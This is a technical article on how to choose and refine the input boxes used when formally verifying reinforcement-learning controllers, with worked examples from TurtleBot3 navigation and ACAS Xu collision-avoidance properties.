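# Setting and refining input neighbourhoods for verifying neural network controllers

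## Neural network controllers and the properties verified about them

A neural network controller, also called a policy, is a neural network that reads the current state of a machine, such as the distance readings of a robot or the relative position of a nearby aircraft, and outputs the machine's next action. Verifying a controller means proving that it never chooses certain actions in any state of a given set, including states that nobody has tested. The set is usually a box, with one interval for each input of the network. The literature calls this box a neighbourhood because it tends to surround a single state of interest. A person or a program has to choose the box, and the choice affects what a proof means and how long a computer needs to find one.

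### How reinforcement learning trains a controller

Many controllers come from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, mostly in simulation. At each step the controller receives a state and picks an action, and the environment returns the next state together with a reward, a number that the designer has defined to express success (progress towards a goal, say). The usual formal model is the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to another, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights of the network so as to raise the expected value of

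r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. A network that chooses among three actions typically has three outputs, one score per action, and the machine carries out the action with the highest score.

A robot trained only on this objective will take unsafe shortcuts if they increase its reward. Safe reinforcement learning therefore adds a cost signal, a second number from the environment that is positive when an interaction was unsafe, for example when the robot hit a wall. In the simplest approach, the designer subtracts a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward as a penalty and trains as before. This multiple is hard to choose. If it is too low, the robot will go faster even when this causes collisions, and if it is too high, the robot may learn to stand still.

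Alternatively, training can maximise the reward subject to the constraint that the expected cost, summed over an episode, stays below a limit d. The Lagrangian method subtracts a penalty from the reward objective, equal to a multiplier λ times the amount by which the accumulated cost exceeds d. Training raises λ while the cost is above d and lowers it while the cost is below, so the designer chooses the tolerable cost rather than the value of λ.

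Both methods work on totals and averages. An unsafe action in a state that comes up once in ten thousand episodes hardly changes the accumulated cost, and a limit above zero allows some unsafe actions. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, argue for formal verification because trained controllers can also fail under rare conditions that testing cannot rule out. Some researchers instead put a "shield" around the learner, a component that provably keeps its behaviour within given safety constraints during training and deployment. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that this approach needs a correct and useful abstraction of the environment, which remains hard to produce. Verifying the trained network's individual decisions does not require such an abstraction.

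### Preconditions and postconditions

Suppose a small robot has a few distance sensors, knows roughly where its goal lies, and can drive forward, turn left or turn right. The robot must not drive forward when an obstacle is close ahead. Marzari and colleagues use a robot of this kind, with laser range sensors, as their running example.

To hand this requirement to a computer, a designer has to write it as a property, which has two halves. The precondition is the neighbourhood X, the set of inputs that count as "obstacle close ahead": a low interval for the front sensor, and some interval for each remaining input. The postcondition is what the controller's output must satisfy on all of them. If y₀, y₁ and y₂ are the scores for forward, left and right, it reads

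max(y₁, y₂) > y₀ for every input in X.

The property requires that, for every input in X, at least one of the turns outscores driving forward.

The postcondition does not require the robot to turn in a sensible direction, so a robot that turned into a wall on its left would satisfy it. Most of the property's meaning depends on the precondition, which determines the physical situations that count as "close ahead". Marzari and colleagues describe the precondition as typically a neighbourhood around a nominal state, wide enough to capture sensor noise or errors in estimating the state. Safety and robustness can then be the same property, because proving that no input near a given state triggers the unsafe action also proves that small disturbances cannot cause it.

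Some sources describe the safe outputs in the second half, as above, and others describe the unsafe ones. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, does the latter. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that its tools read each specification as the definition of a counterexample. The tools prove a property by showing that no input fits the definition, so a result of "satisfiable" means that the property is violated.

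### What a verifier does

A verifier takes the network, the precondition and the postcondition, and returns one of three answers: the property holds for every input in the neighbourhood; the property fails, with an input that violates it; or the verifier could not decide, often because time ran out. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) lists these answers as yes, no and unsure.

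A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it always reaches a definite answer given enough time and memory. Neither is worth much alone, since a program that returned "unsure" for every property would still be sound.

One of the two basic ways to check whether a property holds is to search for a counterexample. The verifier encodes the network, the precondition and the negated postcondition as a single set of constraints and uses a solver to check whether any input satisfies them all. If one does, it gives the designer a concrete state to use in debugging. If the solver can show that none does, the property holds.

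The other way is to bound all outputs at once. The verifier propagates the whole input box through the network, layer by layer, to compute an outer estimate, a set that contains every output the network can produce from that box. If the estimate contains no unsafe outputs, the property holds. If it contains only unsafe outputs, the property fails. If it contains both safe and unsafe outputs, the question remains open, because the network may not be able to produce the unsafe ones.

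A tiny network shows where the slack comes from. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives one that computes the larger of two numbers as

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂),

where ReLU, the most common building block of such networks, passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Let both inputs range from 0 to 1, and let the property be that the output never exceeds 1.5. It obviously holds, since the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1. But interval bounds treat each term separately. The first term lies between 0 and 1, the second too, and the third is always 0, so the estimate for the output runs from 0 to 2, and the verifier cannot decide. The estimate allows both terms to equal 1 together, which would need x₂ to be 0 and 1 at the same time.

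If both intervals shrink to 0.4–0.6, the estimate becomes 0.4 to 0.8, the true range is 0.4 to 0.6, and the proof succeeds. The width w of each interval and the excess at the top of the estimate have both fallen from 1 to 0.2. They are exactly proportional only because the example is so simple, but the trend is general. Everett notes that the approximations become looser as the input set grows. Verifiers respond by using tighter approximations or by splitting the box into smaller ones.

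### Why exact answers can be expensive

Each ReLU unit is either on (it passes its input through) or off (it outputs zero). If every unit's state is fixed, the network becomes a linear function, and looking for a counterexample becomes a linear programming problem, which computers can solve in polynomial time. But there can be too many on-off patterns to check one by one. Each network in ACAS Xu, a much-studied family of aircraft collision-avoidance controllers, has 300 ReLU units and so up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

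Most of those patterns can never occur inside a given box. A unit whose input stays positive over the whole neighbourhood is always on, so the verifier need not consider the case where it is off. Narrower boxes leave more units settled in this way. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses a tool called Relusplitter to rewrite a network into an equivalent one with fewer settled units, which makes the same property harder to verify.

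No known method avoids the combinations in every case, because finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete. It is therefore as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem. Bollig proves this hardness by translating a classic problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three variables or negated variables with "or", and the problem is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause.

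The translation gives the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause "X₁ or X₂ or X₃" the network computes

1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃),

which is 0 if all three inputs are 0 and 1 for every other combination of zeros and ones. A negated variable enters as 1 − x. With k clauses, the sum of these terms reaches k exactly when every clause is true. Inputs can also take values such as 0.3, which stand for neither true nor false, so the network computes a check for each of them:

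ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.5.

This is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1, so the formula has a solution if and only if some input makes the sum k and all the checks zero. A verifier that could always find such inputs quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

Strictly, finding a violation is NP-complete, while proving that none exists is coNP-complete. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) proves that finding a violation remains NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

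These statements describe the worst case and predict little about any particular controller. The competition includes a benchmark that applies much the same translation to 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables, and four of the 13 competing tools solved all 100.

### How well verifiers work now

The ACAS Xu results are more relevant to controllers because these networks have only five inputs. When researchers first posed the ten properties, verification took from seconds to days per case, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools decided all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination. The property holds in 139 of them and fails in 47. For image classifiers, the best tool decided 63.3% of a set of 60 robustness properties. The organisers had chosen that set to be difficult, and it included 18 properties that a leading verifier had failed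 to decide in 1,000 seconds, so the figure reflects the limit of what is feasible rather than average performance.

Controllers trained by reinforcement learning fall between these cases. Marzari and colleagues compared tools on controllers for simulated tasks such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and found that methods based on bounds began to outperform exact solvers as the number of properties grew. This matters when checking many neighbourhoods, or checking them repeatedly during training.

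Soundness is a property of an algorithm, and the program that implements it can still have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted at least one wrong result or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools. Most of the errors came from one unfinished entrant, but the overall winner also had one. Rounding causes another problem, which better programming will not entirely remove. Proofs usually assume exact real numbers, but computers run networks in rounded arithmetic, so an input very close to the boundary can count as a violation on one machine and not on another. The 2026 rules required every submitted counterexample to lie exactly inside the stated neighbourhood, because any tolerance would have enlarged the neighbourhood and so changed the problem.

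### One decision or a whole run

The checks described so far concern a single decision, in which the controller maps an input to an action and the environment plays no part. Marzari and colleagues call this step-wise verification and distinguish it from multi-step verification, which checks whether the controller and its environment together can ever reach an unsafe state. Step-wise verification has the most mature tools, and general-purpose network verifiers can do it without a model of the environment. Multi-step verification needs such a model and far more computation, and only three methods in their survey's table attempt it. Small errors can add up over a run even when every decision passes its check, and a proof about the closed loop has to account for this.

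### Who chooses the box

In the survey's formal statement of the step-wise problem, the verifier takes the network, the postcondition and the neighbourhood as inputs. It can prove or refute a claim about the neighbourhood, but it cannot determine whether that neighbourhood was the right one to check.

The box has to pick out the states in which the robot's rule, "never forward", makes sense. With a clear path ahead, driving forward is the right action, and a controller that obeyed the rule in every state would be useless. Other properties can be checked over every possible state. The competition benchmark cersyve does this for control tasks with two to six state variables, and three tools decided all 12 of its cases. Its properties concern safety certificates, which are meant to hold everywhere.

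If the box is too small, the proof takes little compute but doesn't cover a sensor reading slightly outside the box, which may be the reading the robot gets. If the box is too large, the bounds loosen, and the verifier may run out of time or return a counterexample in which the obstacle is far away and driving forward is harmless. Training the controller to avoid such cases will make the robot overly cautious. A box of sensible size in the wrong place can yield a correct proof about states the robot never visits, while the collisions happen elsewhere. A designer who knows the robot's sensors and stopping distance can try to choose the box's size and position by hand. A program can instead draw boxes around states where the controller has already failed, or let a verifier split and stretch them. It is not obvious in advance which of these produces the safer robot.

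## What a neighbourhood claims about the states inside it

A verifier receives a neighbourhood as a list of intervals, without the reason for choosing them. The meaning of a proof depends on whether the intervals describe the readings a noisy sensor could return in one situation, many different situations in which the robot must not drive forward, or the places where a run may begin.

### Noise, hazards and starting points

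In a noise neighbourhood there is one true state and many possible readings of it. A robot stands 0.5 metres from a wall, say, but its sensor may return anything from 0.48 to 0.52, and the controller should do the same thing for all of these readings. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) gives the usual definition for networks that choose the highest of several outputs. Written with a width w, it requires that

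argmax f(x′) = argmax f(x) for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ w/2 in each input i,

where x is the centre of the box, f(x) is the list of outputs and argmax is the position of the highest one. If the output is a continuous quantity, the requirement becomes that it moves by no more than a set amount. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) checks a property of this kind around the points on which a drone's controller was trained.

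A hazard neighbourhood contains many different true states, all of which forbid the same action. Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli (2023), in *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give an example for a robot with five distance sensors, whose readings run from 0 to 1. The robot must not drive forward if its inputs lie in these intervals:

- front sensor: 0 to 0.05
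- the sensors on either side of it: 0.03 to 0.08
- the two outermost sensors: 0.95 to 1
- distance and heading of the goal: −1 to 1, which allows any goal position

The last line is there because driving into an obstacle is wrong wherever the goal is. It does not represent sensor noise, since no usable sensor is that inaccurate.

A controller that turns left when the goal is on the left and right when it is on the right can satisfy this hazard property, but it would fail a noise property on the same box because its action changes. Conversely, a controller that drives forward on every input in the box is consistent but always wrong. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) makes this point about classifiers, and therefore counts consistency as robustness only if the network is correct at the centre.

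A set of starting states X₀ is used for what Marzari and colleagues call multi-step verification in their 2026 survey. The requirement is that no run beginning in X₀ ever reaches a collision. This doesn't forbid any particular action in those states, and driving forward may be the right action in all of them.

A noise neighbourhood and a hazard neighbourhood can be the same box. In the survey's example of noisy readings of a single obstacle straight ahead, one proof covers both safety and robustness. However, forbidding one action amounts to requiring another only when there are just two actions. Otherwise it is weaker than robustness as defined above, since the controller may still switch between left and right from one reading to the next. This is often acceptable. *DeepSafe* (2017) gives the example of a network that must never mistake a green traffic light for a red one, but may be allowed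 to mistake it for yellow.

### Two readings of "never select this action"

The postcondition given earlier for the robot was max(y₁, y₂) > y₀: at least one of the turns outscores driving forward. Some papers print a different condition. Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, express "never select action k" as

yₖ < yᵢ for every other action i,

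and the property for the five-sensor robot has the same form. Taken literally, the inequality requires the forbidden action to have the lowest score of all. But a robot that carries out the highest-scoring action will avoid the forbidden one as long as its score is not the highest.

Three sets of scores show the difference:

| Forward | Left | Right | Action taken | Forward is not the highest | Forward is the lowest |
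|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | forward | no | no |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | right | yes | no |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | right | yes | yes |

In the middle row the robot turns right, as it should, and yet its scores break the printed inequality because forward outscores left.

Marchesini and colleagues' procedure avoids this mistake. It subtracts the forbidden action's score from every score and counts a violation only if the largest difference is zero or less. In the top row, which is their worked example, the differences are 0, −2 and −1, so it counts as a violation. In the middle row they are 0, −1 and 1, so it does not. The 2023 paper by Marzari and colleagues also explains that the implementation checks only which action the controller selects.

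The mistake may come from reversing the correct formula for the opposite requirement. To prove that a classifier always chooses label c, a verifier must show that c scores higher than every other label (*DualApp*, 2022). The negation of this is "some other label scores at least as high as c", but reversing the inequality sign gives "c scores below every other label".

A verifier given the printed inequality would return counterexamples in which the robot behaves well, and more of them as the number of actions grows. With six actions, as in the robot experiments of Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli, the forbidden action is last in one sixth of all possible rankings and is not first in five sixths. The printed inequality also cannot be satisfied when a state forbids two actions. Suppose there are obstacles ahead and on the left, one property forbids moving forward, another forbids turning left,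 and their boxes overlap. In the overlap, the inequalities would require both y₀ < y₁ and y₁ < y₀, which is impossible. Under the weaker condition, the controller satisfies both properties by turning right.

### From a proof to a safe decision

Suppose a verifier has proved that a controller never selects "forward" in a given hazard neighbourhood. The conclusion that the robot will not drive into anything needs four further premises:

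1. Driving forward is unsafe in the state at the centre of the box.
2. Driving forward is unsafe in every other state in the box.
3. The box contains the dangerous states that the robot will meet.
4. Avoiding the unsafe action for one step is enough to avoid the collision.

The verifier checks none of them, because each is about the world or about how the robot moves through it.

The premise about the centre is trivial when an obstacle is straight ahead, but less certain when a program infers it from a collision. CROP, a method by Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli, takes the state just before a collision and forbids the action the robot took there. If the robot was standing still when a moving obstacle hit it, the new property forbids standing still, even though driving forward might also have led to a collision.

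### Boxes that straddle a change in the right action

Suppose the robot moves 0.05 per step, so that driving forward is unsafe at front readings up to 0.05 and harmless for the next step above that. A box whose front interval runs from 0 to 0.08 then includes both states where the robot should stop and states where it can still drive forward. A counterexample at 0.07 is therefore harmless, and a controller that satisfies the property stops earlier than it needs to.

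A hazard neighbourhood that is too large usually reduces performance rather than safety. The exception is a neighbourhood that includes states where the forbidden action is the only safe one. For example, suppose a property forbids turning left near a wall on the left, but its intervals are so wide that they include states where the way ahead and the right are blocked and there is still just enough room to turn left. A proof of this property guarantees that the robot will not use its only way out in those states.

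Noise neighbourhoods are not conservative in this way. If the right action changes somewhere inside the box, proving that the controller's action never changes also proves that it is wrong for some states in the box. Work on image classifiers has generally assumed that the true class does not change within the neighbourhood, sometimes explicitly. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), for example, assumes a region around each image in which a human could not tell the images apart, so that all of them have the same true class.

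Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that boxes used in practice can violate this assumption. They studied a network for recognising handwritten digits with a proof that, for 87% of test images, its answer matches the original image's label even when every pixel changes by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They looked for changes within this limit that turn one digit into another. Their program searched for the nearest image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts that leave a digit recognisable, and they also made some images by hand. They then asked people to label the results.

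At the limit of 0.4, people changed their answer for 37% of the automatically made images and 88% of the handmade ones. At 0.3, the figures fell to 21% and 26%. The network agreed with the human labels on 60% of the automatic images at 0.4 and on 12% of the handmade ones, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the wrong answer on part of the box. The researchers built these images to cause trouble, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary sensor noise. They still count against the proof, because it is supposed to hold for every image in the box.

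Shrinking the box doesn't fully solve the problem. For an image x, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that alters the right answer. A network that is robust only up to ε* may still misclassify x after a larger change that preserves the right answer. A network that is robust beyond ε* ignores some changes that alter the right answer. Both errors can occur at the same image, because a large change in one direction may mean nothing while a small one in another direction changes the digit. A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one that always places inputs with the same answer closer together than inputs with different answers is as hard as the classification task, because one could then classify any input by looking up its nearest labelled neighbour.

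This difficulty is milder for a controller with a handful of physical inputs. The designer often knows which inputs determine whether an action is safe, and can give each input its own width. In the five-sensor example, w is 0.05 for the front sensor and 2 for the goal heading. A box with equal widths would have been either far too wide for the front sensor or needlessly narrow for the goal heading.

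One remedy for classifiers is to relax the postcondition near a boundary. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) allows the label to change there, provided the network's confidence in each label does not jump by more than a set amount. Most other remedies adjust the region. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) sizes each region separately, because a single radius either makes the balls around neighbouring examples of different classes overlap or is so small that it sacrifices possible robustness elsewhere. *Adaptive Neighbourhoods for the Discovery of Adversarial Examples* (2021) sets the size from the complexity of the problem and the density of the data, and *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* (2023) cuts off each ball where another data point becomes the nearest one.

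*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) requires the network to keep its label constant only where an ideal predictor would. That is the right requirement, but nobody can evaluate it without knowing the ideal predictor, so the paper proposes a substitute based on data. A controller trained by reinforcement learning usually lacks labelled data, since nobody has listed the right action for a large sample of states. A cost signal provides some of this information by marking certain actions as unsafe in certain states.

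### States outside the box, and states that cannot occur

The five-sensor box requires the two outermost sensors to read at least 0.95. A robot in a corridor, with an obstacle at 0.04 in front and walls at 0.6 on both sides, is therefore outside the box, and a proof on the box does not rule out driving forward there. If all combinations of readings count equally, the box contains 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000, of the inputs with a front reading of 0.05 or less. The box was meant as an illustration, and many of the combinations it leaves out are rare or impossible. Marchesini and colleagues note that robots run into unsafe states that no hand-written precondition contains, and their program adds a new property when this happens.

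Verifying many boxes leaves the same kind of gap. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) covers how to verify large sets of boxes efficiently, but states that the results guarantee nothing for boxes around unseen inputs. Checking every possible input would close the gap, but verifiers that attempt this cannot handle networks as large as local verifiers can. In the drone study, the verifier's limitations also restricted the robustness check to boxes around training points.

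A box can also contain too much, because it lets every input vary independently. Real sensor readings depend on each other. Suppose that neighbouring beams of the distance sensor are 30 degrees apart and that the front beam and the two next to it all hit the same flat wall. If the readings from left to right are a, b and c, then geometry requires

1/a + 1/c = 1.73/b,

whatever the angle of the wall. (The number 1.73 is twice the cosine of 30 degrees.) Readings of 0.05 on the left and 0.05 in front therefore fix the one on the right at about 0.068, but the box allows everything from 0.03 to 0.08. Posts and corners can produce other combinations. In a building with nothing but long flat walls, though, most of the box would describe scenes that don't exist.

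A proof over a neighbourhood that includes impossible inputs still covers all the possible ones, but the impossible inputs make it harder to find. A counterexample may also be a scene that the robot could never see, so whether a real scene could produce it is worth checking before retraining the controller because of it. The survey by Marzari and colleagues describes a similar problem for controllers with memory, whose behaviour also depends on an internal state. The sets that verifiers use for this state can include values that no actual history would produce. Working out which states the robot can reach requires a model of the environment.

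### When one step is not enough

The robot example uses a limit of 0.05 because, even at top speed, the robot cannot hit an obstacle further away than that in the next step. This works for a slow robot that can stop at once. But a vehicle that needs a distance of 0.09 to stop will crash whatever it does once the front reading is down to 0.05. A proof that it never accelerates in that neighbourhood would be correct but useless. The neighbourhood has to lie further from the obstacle, where braking can still prevent a crash.

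Even a well-placed box forbids only one action, such as turning into a wall. The robot could still alternate between turning left and right without making progress, and each turn would pass its check.

### What changes with the size of the box

Let P be the set of all inputs on which the controller meets the postcondition. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) formulates verification as checking whether the neighbourhood X lies entirely inside P. If it does, so does every smaller box inside X, and the smaller boxes need no separate verification. Similarly, if no run from the set of starting states X₀ ends in a collision, no run from a part of X₀ does either.

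Counterexamples carry over in the opposite direction, from a small box to every larger box around it, because the input that violates the property lies in those boxes too. But a counterexample in a large box need not lie in a given smaller one. For example, suppose the property is that the controller does not drive forward, and the controller drives forward whenever the front reading is above 0.06. On the interval from 0 to 0.08, a verifier may return 0.07 as a counterexample, but the property holds on the interval from 0 to 0.05. If a counterexample lies outside the smaller box, the verifier must be run separately on that box.

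A noise neighbourhood should extend no further than the nearest state where a different action is right. Researchers use the largest provable radius to measure how robust a network is, as *DualApp* describes. But the digit experiments show that a larger radius is not always better, since more robust networks disagreed with people more often on the altered images.

The accuracy of the sensor sets a lower limit, and the two limits can conflict. Suppose readings are off by up to 0.03 in either direction and driving forward is unsafe at true distances up to 0.05. A reading of 0.06 may then come from a true distance of 0.04, where the robot must not advance, or from 0.08, where it could. A controller that relies on this reading alone cannot choose the best action in both cases. It can choose a safe one if the hazard neighbourhood includes every reading that a dangerous state could produce, which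 means raising the upper end of the front interval from 0.05 to 0.08. The robot will then sometimes stop unnecessarily at true distances between 0.05 and 0.11.

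## Setting a neighbourhood by hand from task knowledge

To write a hazard neighbourhood by hand, a designer starts from an accident and works back to the readings that come just before it. This takes five decisions: which hazard to prevent, what distance separates safe from unsafe, where that distance falls on the network's input scale, what interval to give each other input, and which action to forbid. The TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot common in research, is a useful example because several studies have published different intervals for it.

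### From a hazard to an interval

Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) give the fullest derivation in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*. Their robot has seven laser beams, spaced 30 degrees apart across the half-circle in front of it. It can drive 5 cm forward or turn 30 degrees to the left or right. Because it turns on the spot, only driving forward can cause a collision, and the most obvious hazard is an obstacle straight ahead.

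The laser sits at the centre of the robot, so it never reads less than 0.135 metres, the space the robot's own body takes up. Amir and colleagues found that the robot needs a reading of at least 0.185 metres to drive one step forward safely. The difference is the length of one step. Their interval for the front beam therefore runs from 0.135 to 0.185. Starting the interval at 0 would have been just as safe, but it would have added readings that cannot occur.

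Similar reasoning works for a vehicle that cannot stop at once. If its body extends b metres in front of the sensor, and it travels at speed v, makes a decision every t seconds and brakes with deceleration a, then driving on is unsafe up to a reading of about

b + vt + v²/(2a) + e,

where vt is the distance it covers before the next decision, v²/(2a) is the braking distance and e is the largest error of the sensor. For the TurtleBot3, b is 0.135, vt is 0.05, and the derivation treats the other two terms as zero. Unless speed is one of the network's inputs, v has to be the top speed, since the same reading can come up at any speed.

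The result then has to go onto the network's input scale. Amir and colleagues limit the laser to a range of one metre, so 0.185 metres simply becomes 0.185. Marchesini and colleagues used the same type of robot with 11 beams. They measured that at top speed it needs a normalised distance of at least 0.05 to turn away from an obstacle in front, and they gave the front beam an interval from 0 to 0.05. How far that is in the real world depends on the scaling. The TurtleBot3's laser measures distances from 0.12 to 3.5 metres, according to *Accelerated Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), and there are several reasonable ways to map them onto a scale from 0 to 1:

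| Scaling | Distance at 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Divide the reading by 3.5 m | 17.5 cm |
| Map 0.12 m to 0 and 3.5 m to 1 | 28.9 cm |
| Cap the reading at 1 m | 5 cm |

The first distance is close to Amir and colleagues' 18.5 cm. The last would lie inside the robot's body, so the box would contain no real states and a proof over it would be useless.

The right size for the box also depends on what the measured distance represents. Marchesini and colleagues' 0.05 is the minimum distance at which a robot moving at top speed can still turn away. A TurtleBot3 that is closer than this can still stop and turn on the spot, so a property that forbids driving forward below 0.05 is useful. For a vehicle that can turn only while moving and covers a distance s in each step, the box has to extend to 0.05 + s so that the turn starts in time.

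### Intervals for the other inputs

The studies agree roughly on the front beam and disagree about everything else:

| | Marchesini and colleagues | Marzari and colleagues | Amir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of beams | 11 | 5 | 7 |
| Front beam | 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.05 | 0.135 to 0.185 |
| Beams next to it | 0 to 1 | 0.03 to 0.08 | 0.2 to 1 |
| Remaining beams | 0 to 1 | 0.95 to 1 | 0.2 to 1 |
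| Goal | anywhere | anywhere | at least 0.2 away |

An input can range over its full interval if the forbidden action is wrong at every value of that input. Driving into an obstacle is wrong in a corridor, a doorway or an open hall, so Marchesini and colleagues leave the other ten beams free. Their box contains every state in which the front beam hits something close. The box misses obstacles that the front beam does not hit, such as a table leg slightly to one side.

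The narrow version, which Marzari and colleagues use as an illustration, describes only an obstacle about three beams wide in an otherwise open space. Such a box is usually much easier to verify, and a counterexample is easy to picture. But the box leaves out the corridor described earlier and nearly every other place where a robot might meet an obstacle.

Amir and colleagues chose something in between. They count driving forward as a fault only if the robot has a better option, so they require all the other beams to read at least 0.2, which leaves room to turn. For obstacles slightly to the left or right, they add two more boxes, in which the beam on that side reads 0.135 to 0.185 and all others read at least 0.2. Driving forward is forbidden in all three boxes.

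With these intervals, the box for obstacles straight ahead includes flat walls at 17.3 to 18.5 cm but none closer. When the three front beams all hit one flat wall, their readings satisfy the relation given earlier, 1/a + 1/c = 1.73/b, where b is the front reading and a and c are its neighbours. Both neighbours can read 0.2 or more, as the box requires, only if b is at least 0.173.

Suppose the robot faces a long wall 20 cm away. None of the three properties applies, so it may drive forward to 15 cm. The front reading is now dangerously low, but the neighbouring beams read 17.3 cm, which puts the state outside all three boxes. A controller could therefore drive forward again and hit the wall while satisfying all three published properties. Lowering the limit for the neighbouring beams would cover this case, provided the robot can still turn there.

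### Checking that the properties can hold together

A designer who writes several properties has to make sure that some controller could satisfy them all. Marchesini and colleagues' main properties forbid driving forward when an obstacle is close in front, turning left when one is close on the left, and turning right when one is close on the right. If each property limits one beam to between 0 and 0.05 and leaves the others free, all three boxes contain the states in which the robot is at the closed end of a narrow passage, with obstacles on all three sides, and the properties together forbid all three moves there.

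If the robot has only these three actions, no network can satisfy all three properties. In the overlap they would require

y₀ < max(y₁, y₂), y₁ < max(y₀, y₂) and y₂ < max(y₀, y₁),

but at least one of the three scores is the highest, and the inequality for that score fails. More training will not help. The overlap is small, because it takes up 0.05 × 0.05, or one part in 400, of each box. An otherwise perfect controller would break the three properties on shares of their boxes that add up to at least 0.25%, and a verifier would return a counterexample to at least one of them every time.

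The designer can find such conflicts before training, without a network or a verifier. Boxes overlap if, for every input, their largest lower end does not exceed their smallest upper end. The designer has to check every group of properties that together forbid all the robot's actions. Comparing the boxes in each group two at a time is enough, because boxes that all overlap in pairs also have a point in common.

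One way to resolve a conflict is to give the robot an action that satisfies every property. The robot in Marzari and colleagues' experiments has six actions, including standing still, which satisfies all three properties in the dead end. Whether standing still is safe depends on whether the obstacles move. Narrower intervals can also resolve the conflict. If the box for "no forward" requires the left beam to read at least 0.95 and the box for "no left" requires it to read at most 0.05, the two cannot overlap. But this removes the dead end from the verified states without making the robot safer there. Amir and colleagues avoid the conflict because all their collision properties forbid the same action, so a turn satisfies them all.

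### The aircraft properties that set the pattern

Hand-written boxes of this kind go back to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which defined ten properties for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. The system's 45 networks replaced a two-gigabyte lookup table, with one network for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed, and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, so the inequalities run in the opposite direction from the robot's.

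The third property concerns another aircraft, the intruder, that is straight ahead and approaching. Its intervals are:

| Input | Interval | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1,500 to 1,800 feet | close |
| Direction of the intruder | −0.06 to 0.06 radians | within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead |
| Intruder's relative heading | at least 3.10 radians | within 2.4 degrees of head-on |
| Own speed | at least 980 feet per second | fast |
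| Intruder's speed | at least 960 feet per second | fast |

The forbidden output is "clear of conflict". Katz and colleagues checked 42 of the networks. They left out three for which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and vertical separation would last at least another 60 seconds, presumably because an alert is unnecessary in those cases. The property held for all 42, and the proofs took about eight hours in total.

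Because the intervals are in physical units, a reader can work out what the proof covers. The two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so at 1,800 feet they are less than a second apart. A strong turn changes the heading by 3 degrees per second, which would move the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time. The proof therefore shows that the system is still giving an alert in the last second, but not that it gave one early enough to help. Katz and colleagues leave it to future work to verify that following the advisories avoids collisions.

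The heading interval covers only one side of head-on. Angles in ACAS Xu run from −3.14 to 3.14, so an intruder whose heading is slightly off in the other direction has a value near −3.14, which is outside the box. A single interval cannot cover both sides without including every angle in between. The same problem arises in the sixth property with the direction of the intruder, so that property uses two intervals, which give two boxes.

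Counterexamples can also show that the designer's expectation was wrong. Under the second property, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. This property failed for 35 of the 36 networks, but people later judged the failure acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. The eighth property also failed, on an input where the network's output differed from the lookup table's. This confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulations, and the plan was to retrain the network. A robot trained by trial and error usually has no such table, so its designer has to judge each counterexample from knowledge of the task alone.

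### Widths taken from sensor noise

To set a noise neighbourhood, the designer needs to know about the sensor rather than the hazard. Everett describes boxes with a separate width for each input, where the width is zero if the controller knows that input exactly. If the sensor's errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, he suggests extending the interval by 2σ on either side of the reading, which gives a width of w = 4σ. The interval then contains the true value about 95% of the time.

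That figure applies to a single reading. If the errors of 11 beams are independent, all 11 true values lie inside the box only about 60% of the time. To raise this to 95%, each interval has to extend about 2.8σ on either side.

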